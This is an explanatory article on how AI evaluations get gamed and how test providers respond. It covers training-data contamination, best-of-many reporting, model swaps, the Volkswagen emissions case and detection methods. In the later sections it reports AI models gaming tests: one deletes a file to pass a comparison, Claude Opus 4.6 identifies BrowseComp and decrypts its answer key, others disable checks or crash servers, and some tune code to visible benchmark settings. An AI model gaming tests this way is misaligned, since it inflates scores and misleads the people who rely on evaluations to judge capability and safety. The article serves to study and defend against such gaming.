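# Making AI evaluations hard to game: why test providers withhold content and how that shapes access

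## What evaluation providers do and what counts as gaming a test

In an AI evaluation, someone gives a model a set of tasks, scores its answers and reports the result, usually as a single number. Developers quote these numbers when they launch a model, customers use them to compare models, and governments have begun to use them in judging whether a model is dangerous. People therefore have reasons to raise the number without building a better model, and much of the design of AI tests, including the rules about who may see the questions, is a response to this.

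An evaluation provider is the organisation that writes, holds or runs a test. It may be a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a non-profit evaluator such as METR, or a company with a public ranking. The developer, the company that built the model, usually also controls the computers the model runs on, so the provider reaches the model through an API, an interface that carries prompts in and answers out. The model itself can also affect the result, because it can find ways to score highly that neither the provider nor the developer intended. Readers of the result often see little more than the score. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) advise providers to start from the decision those readers face. A test that misses a dangerous ability can lead to a risky release, while one that is too strict can hold back a harmless model and lose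 credibility.

Suppose a provider wants to know how well models find faults in software. It writes fifty short programs, each with exactly one faulty line. Each program is a test item, and the line numbers of the faults form the answer key. A scorer, here a few lines of code, compares each of the model's replies with the key and awards a point for a match. An aggregation rule then turns the fifty results into a percentage correct, with 80% or more counting as "competent".

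Even here the scoring involves a judgement about whether to give partial credit. A model that narrows the fault down to two lines and picks the wrong one gets no credit. Gekker and colleagues, who work on cybersecurity tests, note that all-or-nothing scoring is suitable when the concern is models acting alone, but partial credit is suitable when the concern is models helping a human attacker, who may need help with only one step.

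### What a provider wants, and why it can't have all of it

The provider has competing goals for the bug test. It should measure only fault-finding, stay informative for years, give the same result when someone else runs it, cost little, and be hard to game. Gaming means raising the score without a matching rise in the ability or safety property that the provider set out to measure.

If the provider publishes its fifty programs, anyone can rerun the test, and somebody will probably notice that program 31 has two faulty lines. But developers can also train on all fifty. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a framework for documenting tests, says that keeping data private prevents such leaks but limits reproducibility. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that providers should by default release the test items and each model's response to each one, where law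 and ethics allow, because outsiders need that detail to find bad questions and to check that a test measures what its name suggests.

Using the same test for a long time causes a similar problem. A fixed set of programs lets a reader compare this year's model with one from two years ago, but the longer the set is in use, the more likely it is to leak, and eventually every model may score near 100%. Replacing the programs solves this, but the new scores can't be compared with the old ones. A compromise is to randomise the programs, say by renaming variables and moving the faulty line. Gekker and colleagues see value in this but warn that models may infer the pattern behind the variations, and that a suite whose contents keep changing can become inconsistent.

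Providers must also decide whether to give the model internet access. Working programmers have it, but a model with access may look up a known fault instead of finding it independently. If the provider cuts the connection, the test no longer resembles the work.

Cost can also limit how much of a test is run. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) says maintainers check that their version of a test reproduces the reference results, aiming to come within 5%. Contributors should run the whole test where they can, but they often run a random subset, capped at $100 or 10–20% of the data. That may be enough for a test with thousands of questions, but for the bug test it could mean ten programs, and a model with a 60% chance of getting each program right would get four or fewer right about one time in six.

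### Five ways to raise a score

*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) contrasts AI tests with high-stakes human exams, which have proctors, identity checks and appeals. It adds that teams may train on test sets, make unlimited submissions or report results selectively, "often within current norms". Gaming therefore includes many practices that nobody would call fraud, and some of it is accidental.

Memorising is the familiar case. Someone posts the fifty programs and their answers on a forum, a developer's web crawl picks up the page, and the model learns that the program beginning a certain way goes with "line 14". This is called contamination, which means that the training data contains test items or close copies of them. How much it raises a score depends on the test and the model. Gekker and colleagues relay an example from a cybersecurity test in which the model had to extract hidden text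 from a file. Without running anything, the model wrote out a command and its output, including the correct hidden text, then submitted that text and passed.

A developer can also train narrowly for the task without seeing any test items. If it knew only the format of the bug test, it could still generate ten thousand short programs, each with one faulty line, and train the model on them. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) offers the intuition that a model that has seen three school-style maths problems may have to reason through the fourth, whereas one that has seen 10,000 can treat the next as pattern completion. The line between this and honest training is blurry, but practice counts as gaming to the extent that it raises the test score without making the model better at finding faults in real software.

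Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured something close to this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). Visitors to this public ranking type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% while keeping the amount of training fixed. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test in the Arena's style, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks.

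The next method needs no special training at all. A developer submits many variants of a model and reports the best. Suppose a model has an independent 60% chance on each of the fifty programs. One run will score 60% on average, but the best of ten runs will average about 71%, purely through luck. Singh and colleagues tried this for real by entering the same model in the Arena twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so the gap is what chance would produce, which is exactly the trouble with letting a developer keep the higher one. They also counted 27 private variants that Meta tested in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. (Several of the authors worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had its own models in the Arena. That is a reason to read their complaints about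 favouritism with some care, though it hardly affects the experiment with identical copies.)

Llama 4 is also the standard example of a developer giving evaluators a different model from the one it releases. In April 2025, the organisation behind the Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced on a software blog, Willison 2025). Meta's launch announcement, which Willison also quoted, had partly disclosed this by crediting the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version". The Decoder (2025) reported that the entry's answers, which the Arena published, were longer and more heavily formatted than usual. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when the Arena added it, according to a social media post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

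In the last kind, the model finds the shortcut itself. Gekker and colleagues describe a debugging task whose scorer compared the model's output with the contents of a file. The model deleted the file, output nothing, and got a nearly perfect score. In the bug test, a model with access to the provider's folders might similarly open the answer key. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) separates these two cases because a model that reads the key has learned the answer, while one that deletes the file has only exploited a flaw in the scorer. A provider has to keep the answers out of the model's reach to prevent the first and build a better scorer to prevent the second.

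### The Volkswagen case

Volkswagen's cars are the best-known example of a product that behaved differently under test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of installing software that recognised emissions tests. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* gives the number of vehicles as about 590,000. The vehicles ran their full emission controls only during tests, and on the road the worst of them emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the standard. Volkswagen later agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

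*How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) analyzed Volkswagen's engine software. In an official test, the car sits on rollers and follows a fixed speed profile. The main US city cycle lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Regulators publish the profile so that any independent party can run the test fairly. If the air pressure and the temperatures of the oil, fuel and coolant were within set limits at start-up, Volkswagen's software began the drive in a clean mode meant for tests. It then compared the distance driven over time with up to seven pairs of curves that bounded the profiles of known tests. Once the car had gone outside every pair, the software switched to dirtier settings.

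In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) suggest that Volkswagen couldn't have built such a precise detector without knowing the test in detail. That seems right about the curves, but a detector doesn't have to be precise. It can treat every drive as a test until something rules one out, because a car that runs clean on an ordinary trip doesn't reveal the cheating. Contag and colleagues mention Cadillacs from the early 1990s that ran dirtier whenever the air conditioning was on, because testers left it off. They also found that the Fiat 500X relied on a timer alone, cutting back one emission control 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started. Hiding the speed profile would have done little to stop either, so a tester has to hide or vary every reliable difference between the test and normal use.

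The EPA kept its published tests and added others. A week after the accusation, Bunker (2015), in *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, told manufacturers to expect extra tests under normal driving conditions and warned that certification might take longer. Cook (2015), in *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal*, quoted the agency's Chris Grundler as saying, "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are." Researchers at West Virginia University, rather than the EPA, had uncovered the problem by testing cars on the road, according to Krisher and Daly (2015).

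An AI developer can game a test more easily than Volkswagen could. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the developer probably needs no detector, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout. It can put a different model behind the API during the test. The closest equivalent to a road test is to score the version the public gets, as the Arena did with Llama 4. That works only after release, which is too late if the test was meant to inform the decision to release.

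### Keeping tests private, and what each side can see

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for private tests, using the Volkswagen comparison. Its authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They feared that widely available safety tests could produce models that only look safe, either because test data drifts online and into training or because a developer deliberately trains on the tests to pass an audit. They therefore proposed that developers and auditors consider withholding some evaluations, and make sure these don't overlap too much with the tasks used in training. They were also cautious about publishing because a dataset that tests for dangerous abilities can be used to train them.

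Shevlane and colleagues also identified a selection pressure that exists even when nobody trains on the test. If developers abandon training methods whose models fail, the remaining methods may include some that are merely good at producing models that pass.

Private test items are most effective against memorising, but even there the protection has gaps. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five routes by which answer-related information can reach a model, and find that a private test set closes one of them. For example, a model trained on published case reports may already have seen the answers to a secret medical test drawn from those reports. Other kinds of gaming mostly require different measures. Singh and colleagues want to counter best-of-many reporting with a public cap on private variants (three at a time, for instance) and permanent publication of every score. Bucknall and colleagues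 suggest giving each model version an arbitrary identifier to guard against swapped models, so that a reader could match the tested model to the one on sale without learning anything about how it works.

When a provider tests a model through the developer's API, the developer receives every prompt and could keep it. Developers can collect more prompts by entering more variants of a model. Singh and colleagues raised the share of prompts they collected from 5.9% to 19.4% by running three variants in the Arena instead of one.

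The provider also wants to know how many variants the developer scored before choosing one, whether anyone trained towards the test, and which model finally went on sale, but often it has only the developer's word. OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed only verbally not to train on them. Developers also have secrets to protect, such as model weights and training methods, which is why Bucknall and colleagues treat the problem as one of mutual privacy. They noted in 2025 that external evaluations rest on voluntary agreements, so a developer that dislikes the provider's terms can decline the evaluation.

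## How test items enter training data and raise scores

Once the bug test is online, its programs spread to other pages. Other researchers copy the file into their own projects, somebody writes a tutorial that works through program 14, and a student asks on a forum why line 9 is wrong. A developer later collects web text for pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens. That text may include several copies of program 14, even if nobody at the developer has heard of the bug test.

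### The routes into training data

*K2-Horizon* (2026) lists three ways test items enter training data: web pages that quote them, synthetic data built from them, and public datasets that include a benchmark's test questions. Synthetic data is text that a model writes for use in training. The K2 team trained on about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, and a generator that starts from one leaked program can produce any number of similar exercises.

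Test items also get in after pre-training, when developers fine-tune the model on worked examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. These datasets are much smaller and contain many exam-like problems, so a stray test question doesn't stand out. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA checked this later training data against 30 benchmarks and removed 20,671 samples. These were only about 0.09% of the data, but they matched 1,808 questions from 22 of the benchmarks, or 6% of all the questions checked. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reported a worse case in Olmo 3, a model with public training data. Its reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles.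 The Olmo team had been reporting ZebraLogic scores and has since fixed the error.

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), the paper on the Soofi S model, traces one such leak. GPQA, a set of hard science questions, has no training section. The whole test was released as one block, which the hosting site Hugging Face labels "train" by default. The Soofi pipeline was meant to gather the training sections of 25 benchmarks, paraphrase them and translate them into German. Because it selected data by label, it included the GPQA test.

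During the final part of pre-training, the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, rose from 32.3 to 43.4. The team didn't notice the leak because the rise was gradual and scores on other benchmarks were climbing by similar amounts. Outsiders found the questions in the published dataset shortly after release. The team then withdrew its GPQA scores and found that the same mistake had added three other benchmarks to the dataset. Nobody knows how much of the 11-point rise came from the leak.

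Even unpublished items can leak, because the developer receives every prompt that a test provider sends through the developer's API. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) warn in *Double Blind Evals* that these prompts could end up in a later training run even if the developer has promised not to log them.

### Why removing exact copies doesn't remove paraphrases

Most filters look for shared runs of words. The K2 team's tool cuts each test question into overlapping runs of eight tokens and searches every training document for them. When it finds one, it extends the match token by token and scores the overlap, giving more weight to rare runs. It deletes the whole document if the score reaches 0.85. The team reports 197,149 matches in 88,625 deleted documents. It scanned for 208 benchmarks but deleted matches only for the 18 whose scores it publishes, so leaked test items may raise K2-Horizon's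 scores on the others. The team says the tool won't find paraphrased or translated items.

Removing exact copies of test items from training data can leave reworded versions behind. If someone takes a faulty program from a test, renames the variables, turns the "for" loop into a "while" loop and rewords the comments, the result may share no run of eight tokens with the original. Yet a model that learns the new version has learned what is wrong with the old one. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that fragments of solutions, records of discussions and text distilled from other models can also survive the removal of exact copies. A looser filter can wrongly match questions that aren't copies. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) gives an example of two different multiple-choice questions that a word-matching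 filter treats as the same because their answer options are laid out alike. That paper also gave early evidence that paraphrases can raise scores, as models trained on reworded test items reached the level of GPT-4 on three popular benchmarks.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much the filters miss. They searched all of Olmo 3's later training data and a 1% sample of its pre-training data for what they call semantic duplicates, training examples that are worded differently from a test item but teach the model how to solve it. They used embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, to find candidates, then had a language model judge a sample of them. They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces test set of competition programming. When they ran several developers' published filters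 on the confirmed duplicates, the best one removed 6.5%. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

This definition of a duplicate is broad, though. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its "duplicate" is another function that does the same. Such functions are common in ordinary code, and a model that learned from them has arguably just learned to program. The 100% figure for MBPP may therefore reflect how common the exercises are as much as it reflects leakage.

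NVIDIA uses a stronger filter on its later training data. It shortlists candidates by both word overlap and embeddings, and then a language model judges each pair. To test the filter, NVIDIA made over 10,000 variants of questions from two benchmarks, disguising them in 13 ways, including paraphrase, translation and cropping. The judge missed 12.5% of the variants from one benchmark and 20.9% from the other, and wrongly flagged only one of a similar number of clean samples. This is much better than word matching, but such searches take a lot of computing. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight high-end processors to embed 260 gigabytes of text, which included only that 1% sample of the pre-training data.

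### The arithmetic of a leak

Let p be the model's true ability, the share of items it would solve without having seen any of them. Suppose it has memorised a share c of the items and answers those correctly at rate m. It still solves the rest at rate p, so

score = (1 − c)p + cm.

With p = 50%, c = 20% and m = 95%, the score is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 95%, or 59%. The inflation is c(m − p), which is 9 points here.

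The same leak helps weak models more. A model with a true ability of 30% would score 43%, a gain of 13 points, while one at 90% would gain only one point. The leak can also change the order of models, because the 50% model scores 59% with it and beats a clean model at 55%. A reader who sees only the 59% can't infer the model's true ability, since the same score could come from a true ability of 55% with a tenth of the items memorised, or of about 44% with three tenths.

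The formula assumes that the memorised items are typical. The score in the example would rise from 50% to 69% if the model would otherwise have failed all of them, and stay at 50% if it would have solved them all anyway.

It would also be a mistake to read c as the share of items that leaked, because models don't memorise everything they see. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a small model on 10,000 clean examples plus three full copies of six benchmarks. Its average score was 53.3%, against 42.5% for the same model fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples. All the items had leaked, and the model still failed almost half of them. On problems from one maths competition, AIME 2025, its score rose from 21.7% to 40%, while on those from another, AMC 2023, it stayed at 77.5%. (Fine-tuning on 1.2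 million clean examples gave a better average than cheating, at 61.2%.)

Leaking some test items can also raise accuracy on the others, contrary to the formula's remaining assumption. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning test built on short stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on that half, and by the same amount on the half the model had never seen. Accuracy did not improve on a separate test of reasoning about detective stories. The researchers call this shallow generalisation, because the model gets better at the whole benchmark but not at the wider skill. In the formula, this means that p rises for this test only.

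They then tried a more realistic dose, adding four rewritten versions of each leaked item to every 10,000 training examples. Three models became 10 to 11 points more accurate on the unseen half than copies fine-tuned on clean data. That is a large effect for contamination that most filters would miss, but it calls for caution. They estimated the dose from MBPP, whose exercises are unusually common, whereas Olmo 3's data contained no natural duplicates of MuSR. Part of Olmo 3's gap arose because the clean copy got worse during training. The detective test is also a weak control, since Olmo 3 scores barely above chance on it. On MBPP, the one benchmark with a more suitable control, rewritten items also raised the score on the control test, from 55.3% to 67%, which looks more like real learning.

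### How inflation grows with copies and model size

Those experiments started with already-trained models. To control the whole process, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained dozens of models from scratch. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with written solutions, into ordinary web text. They kept the total amount of training text the same for each model size, so each extra copy of the test replaced some web text. The models then wrote out full solutions, and software checked the final answers.

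With ten copies or fewer, scores stayed close to those of the clean models, which could solve almost nothing. At around 100 copies they shot up, approaching 100% in many of the most contaminated models. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, at least by a finer measure than the score, namely how well the model predicts the text of the reference solutions. By that measure a single copy already made a difference. Almost every model that had seen one predicted the solutions better than the researchers' fitted curve would allow for a clean model with unlimited computing power. (The curve comes from very small models, so "unlimited" is a long extrapolation.)

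The gains came from reciting memorised solutions. When the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or kept the wording but changed the numbers, accuracy fell to between 0 and 0.04%, however many copies the model had seen. Scores also fell when the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40, since one wrong token can stop a model from reciting the rest of a memorised solution. The drop was largest for long solutions.

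Further training on fresh text after the leak diluted its effect. Fine-tuning on MATH's official training problems made models that had seen few copies better at predicting the test solutions, but made models that had seen more than ten copies worse at it, apparently because these models forgot some of what they had memorised.

The same number of copies probably wouldn't have the same effect on a commercial model, because they would be a much smaller share of its training text. The MATH test set is about 1.4 million tokens long, so a hundred copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training text and a fifth of the smallest's. In the 22 trillion tokens that the K2 team used for several of its models, they would make up less than a thousandth of one percent. The K2 team's filter found 1,619 matches for MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, or about three for each problem. If commercial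 models behave like the small ones, a few exact copies spread through pre-training would hardly change a score. But larger models memorise more readily, and the largest one tested here is far smaller than commercial models.

Two other findings seem to conflict: rewording test items wiped out the gains in Schaeffer and colleagues' study, but training on reworded items produced gains in Spiesberger and colleagues' study. The small models in the first study probably had no mathematical ability to build on and could only repeat memorized answers, whereas Olmo 3, used in the second, could already solve most of the MuSR items and learned from worked reasoning. Commercial models are more like Olmo 3 in this respect, so a provider shouldn't expect rewording its questions to undo a leak.

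### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a leak in a test used across the industry. Each task in SWE-bench comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the repair, and must write a fix. The tests that decide whether the fix passes come from the human programmer's original repair, and the model never sees them. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, and it published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the test.

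When a model failed a task, the test was often at fault. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details of the original fix that a correct solution didn't need. In 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for things the task description never mentioned. One task, for example, described a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a fix for three. The other 5.1% had assorted problems. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the full set of 500 tasks, because OpenAI chose ones that o3 had struggled with. The audit found 82 flawed tasks, which is about 16% of the full set.

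These flaws give an advantage to models that have memorised the answers. In one task with narrow tests, the model had to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", but the task description never mentions that name. A correct solution that uses another name will fail, while a model that has seen the original fix can supply the right one. A model that hasn't seen the fix has almost no chance of passing a task like this, so memorising such a task adds the most to the score.

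GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that this parameter was added in about version 4.1 of the software. This is a grey area because a good programmer may well know a library's release history, but the test was meant to measure whether the model could make the repair, and it passed by using prior knowledge of that repair. If all 31 successes came from memory, they would account for 6.2 points of GPT-5.2's score, slightly more than the whole field's progress over those six months.

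To see how far the problem went, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for information about the test tasks. For each task, GPT-5 received the identifier, description, original fix and tests. It then had 15 turns to elicit details from the other model, and could change its prompts and tactics between turns. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new, task-specific information the response contained. When it rated a case as strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away, and OpenAI's staff read the examples that the company later published.

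All three models could recite fixes. Given the task identifier and part of a sentence from a bug report, GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition the fix had added and named the function it belonged to. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that another fix had changed, and quoted the four lines of code involved and the programmer's comment above them. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the task's description and the new pattern for checking usernames, including the line numbers.

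OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and urged other developers to do the same. It concluded that gains on the test now "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed to the benchmark". The published evidence doesn't fully establish this, though it may well be right. The audit shows that each model had seen at least some of the tasks, but not what share each could recite or how many points this added to its score. OpenAI moved to the public part of a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. OpenAI advised test publishers to protect their files with passwords and developers to filter strictly for canary strings.

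### How leaks are detected, and what each method misses

A canary string is a unique marker that a provider puts in its test files. Developers can search for it and drop the files that contain it, and a model that later produces the marker has almost certainly trained on such a file. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, uses a 28-character marker. The maintainers search a model's output for the exact string, ignoring capitalization and extra spaces, and then for near matches, in case the model gets a character wrong. The same marker is in the public files and on every private item. If a model produces it and the developer never had access to the public files, the maintainers conclude that the private items have leaked. But it's hard to prove that a developer never had access to something public, so a separate marker for the private items would give clearer evidence.

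Canary strings work only if developers choose to filter out the text that contains them. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that they do nothing to stop a developer who wants to train on the test. They also fail when someone copies a question without the marker, and the student who posts program 14 on a forum won't bother to include it. So a model that can't reproduce the string may still have been trained on the questions.

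A provider can make the signal harder to lose by building it into the test's wording as a statistical pattern in word choice. In the experiments in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), the evidence of such a watermark was stronger the more times a model had trained on the test and the more its score had risen as a result. The method also gives the probability that a model that never trained on the test would show evidence this strong, for instance one in a million. But the provider has to add the watermark before publishing the test, and a thorough paraphrase would presumably remove it.

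For tests without a marker, investigators can check whether the model recites them. In an early survey, *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave 31 open models the beginnings of maths problems and solutions and checked whether the models could continue them exactly. One small model, Qwen-1.8B, correctly predicted every five-token sequence they tried in 25 problems from the MATH test set. Around half of the 31 models showed signs of having trained on benchmark data, although this was mostly from the benchmarks' training sections, which developers may legitimately use. Xu and colleagues also compared models' familiarity with the training and test sections, but noted that this comparison can't easily distinguish a model that has seen both from one that has seen neither.

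OpenAI's 15-turn questioning is a more persistent version of the recitation check, and it works on models that outsiders can reach only through an API. It also misses models that were trained on paraphrases or that learned the answers but don't recite them. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a different check, based on the order of the questions, as the most statistically careful. If a model assigns the published order a higher probability than random reshufflings, that is strong evidence that the published file was in its training data. The check can't detect items that entered the training data one at a time or in different words.

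The last method is to compare scores on public items with scores on a held-out set of similar difficulty. If a model does much better on the public items, it has probably seen them. Unlike the other methods, this one also gives an estimate of the inflation. But the estimate is too low if the leak also helps with the held-out items, as it did in the MuSR experiment. Compared with clean training, the realistic dose raised accuracy by 13 to 17 points on the leaked half and by 10 to 11 points on the held-out half. Comparing the two halves would have revealed only 3 to 6 points of the rise. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting results on a different test of the same skill, one on which the model scores well above chance.

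The most direct way to check for leaked test items is to search the training data. Outsiders found leaked test items in the training data of Soofi S and Olmo 3 this way, but they could do so only because both teams had published that data, which most commercial developers don't do. The best-documented leaks therefore tend to come from the most open developers. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against concluding that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated, and add that treating it that way would give other developers a reason to keep their data closed.

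## Models that recognise a test or find its answers while taking it

A developer could remove every copy of the bug test from its training data and still get an inflated score. If the model can search the web during the test, it can paste a line from program 14 into a search engine and find the student's forum question, with the answer underneath. If it can run code, it can also look through the folders on the test machine or download a newer version of the software that already fixes the fault. Searching the training data wouldn't reveal any of this, because the model only finds the answer after the test has begun.

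Test providers can't simply take away tools such as a web browser or a command line, because many providers now want to test agents, which are models that use such tools to work through a task in many steps.

### How Claude Opus 4.6 found the answers to BrowseComp

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are on the web but hard to find. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on it with a single agent and with a group of agents that divided the searching. In March 2026, a month after publishing the scores, Anthropic corrected them. According to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026), a better check for cheating had flagged 11 "unintended solutions" in the multi-agent run. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those 11 questions. The model still answered eight correctly, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

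Nine of the 11 were apparently ordinary leaks, in which the model came across benchmark answers while searching. In the other two, the model worked out which test it was taking. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, it first searched for the answer legitimately, in one case using about 30 million tokens and covering sources in twelve languages. After hundreds of failed searches, it reasoned that such an oddly specific question might come from a benchmark, and it went through the benchmarks it could think of until it identified BrowseComp. The scrambled answers and everything needed to unscramble them were online, and the model recovered the whole answer key. It then confirmed the answer with a normal web search in one case and submitted it straight away in the other.

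The model tried the same thing on 16 other questions, but technical obstacles stopped it. In four cases it searched for the benchmark instead of the answer and never gave a usable answer, so recognising a test can lower a model's score as well as raise it.

In the single-agent run, the better check flagged three unintended solutions that an earlier check had missed. Anthropic marked these as wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Both scores fell by three questions only because Anthropic treated the two runs differently. If it had also marked all 11 multi-agent solutions as wrong, that score would have dropped to 85.94%.

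The rate of unintended solutions was 0.87% with several agents and 0.24% with one. (The Decoder presents these as rates of test recognition, but they match Anthropic's counts of all unintended solutions.) A group of agents probably runs more searches, which gives it more chances to find leaked answers. But the counts are small, at 11 and 3. If both set-ups were equally prone to unintended solutions, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 6% of the time.

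According to The Decoder, Anthropic didn't class the behaviour as a security problem, because nobody had told the model to limit its search. That seems fair, but the two answers still don't show that the model could find the information the questions asked for.

### Cheating in agent tests

Such cases are cheating as defined by Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the provider has implemented it. NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, adds that only the evaluator's intent matters, so a model can cheat without breaking a stated rule or understanding that the shortcut was unwelcome.

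In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported on a search of CAISI's past test logs with an AI tool built for reading them. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, some models looked up the solutions online and succeeded that way in 0.3% of logs. On SWE-bench Verified, models looked at or installed later versions of the code (0.1%) or disabled the checks that their repair had to pass (0.2%). On CAISI's internal CVE-Bench, where the model is supposed to break into a server through a known flaw, some models crashed the server instead and still passed (4.8%, the highest figure).

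These percentages are lower bounds, since the search counts only the cheating it detects. If each log records one attempt, each percentage is also the minimum number of points that cheating added to the average score. For example, if models had succeeded in 30% of attempts on CVE-Bench, at least 4.8 of those 30 points would come from cheating, or about one success in six. An average can also hide differences between models, such as when one cheats often and several never do. NIST points out that such differences make comparisons unfair, because a loophole in effect penalises the models that stick to the task.

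According to NIST, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic found much higher rates of cheating when they tested models on impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. Models can pass an impossible task only by cheating, so CAISI's counts are a better guide to ordinary tests. But those counts come from models of 2025 and earlier, and if cheating rises with capability, they are probably too low for current models.

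Hamin and Edelman advise providers to review transcripts for cheating, using AI tools to help human reviewers, and to close loopholes in the tasks. NIST reports that agents working on SWE-bench Verified found information about future versions in the project's history, so closing loopholes there would include deleting the later history from the model's copy of the code. For CVE-Bench, the scorer could look for evidence that the model got in, and count a crashed server as a failure. Hamin and Edelman also want providers to state the rules in the prompt and to agree on what agents may use in each benchmark. Otherwise, two providers may both report 60% even though only one gave its model web access.

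### Why a hidden setting must also be hard to guess

A provider can show the model the task and hide only the conditions of the final test. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, tried this on 22 tasks that involved writing fast programs for graphics processors. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each started from a working program and revised it over several rounds. After each round, the model was shown how fast its program ran under a few settings, such as particular data sizes. The software kept the new version only if it scored better. At the end, Gallego ran the surviving program once under a hidden setting.

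In 53 runs, the final program was at least 5% faster than the original under the visible settings. In 16 of these (30%), the gain didn't carry over to the hidden setting, although nobody had prompted the models to game the test. Nine of the 16 programs were tuned only to the settings that the model got feedback on, usually by checking which setting they were running under. For example, Opus 4.7 wrote a program that ran eight times as fast as the original under the visible settings but at only 90% of the original's speed under the hidden one. Two more programs failed under the hidden setting, and three relied on a strategy that suited only the visible data. The last two didn't involve gaming, because the hardware was already at its limit in the hidden setting and no program could have run much faster.

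The specifications of three of the 12 cryptography tasks named the hidden setting by mistake. Four programs included a section written for that setting, and all four passed. Gallego then reran the three tasks with and without the disclosure, and all four sections disappeared when the specification no longer named the setting. In one task, GPT-5.5's program ran under the hidden setting at 2.31 times the original speed with the disclosure and at 0.68 times without it. However, the overall pass rate stayed about the same, and the disclosure inflated results only where the hidden setting was very different from the visible ones.

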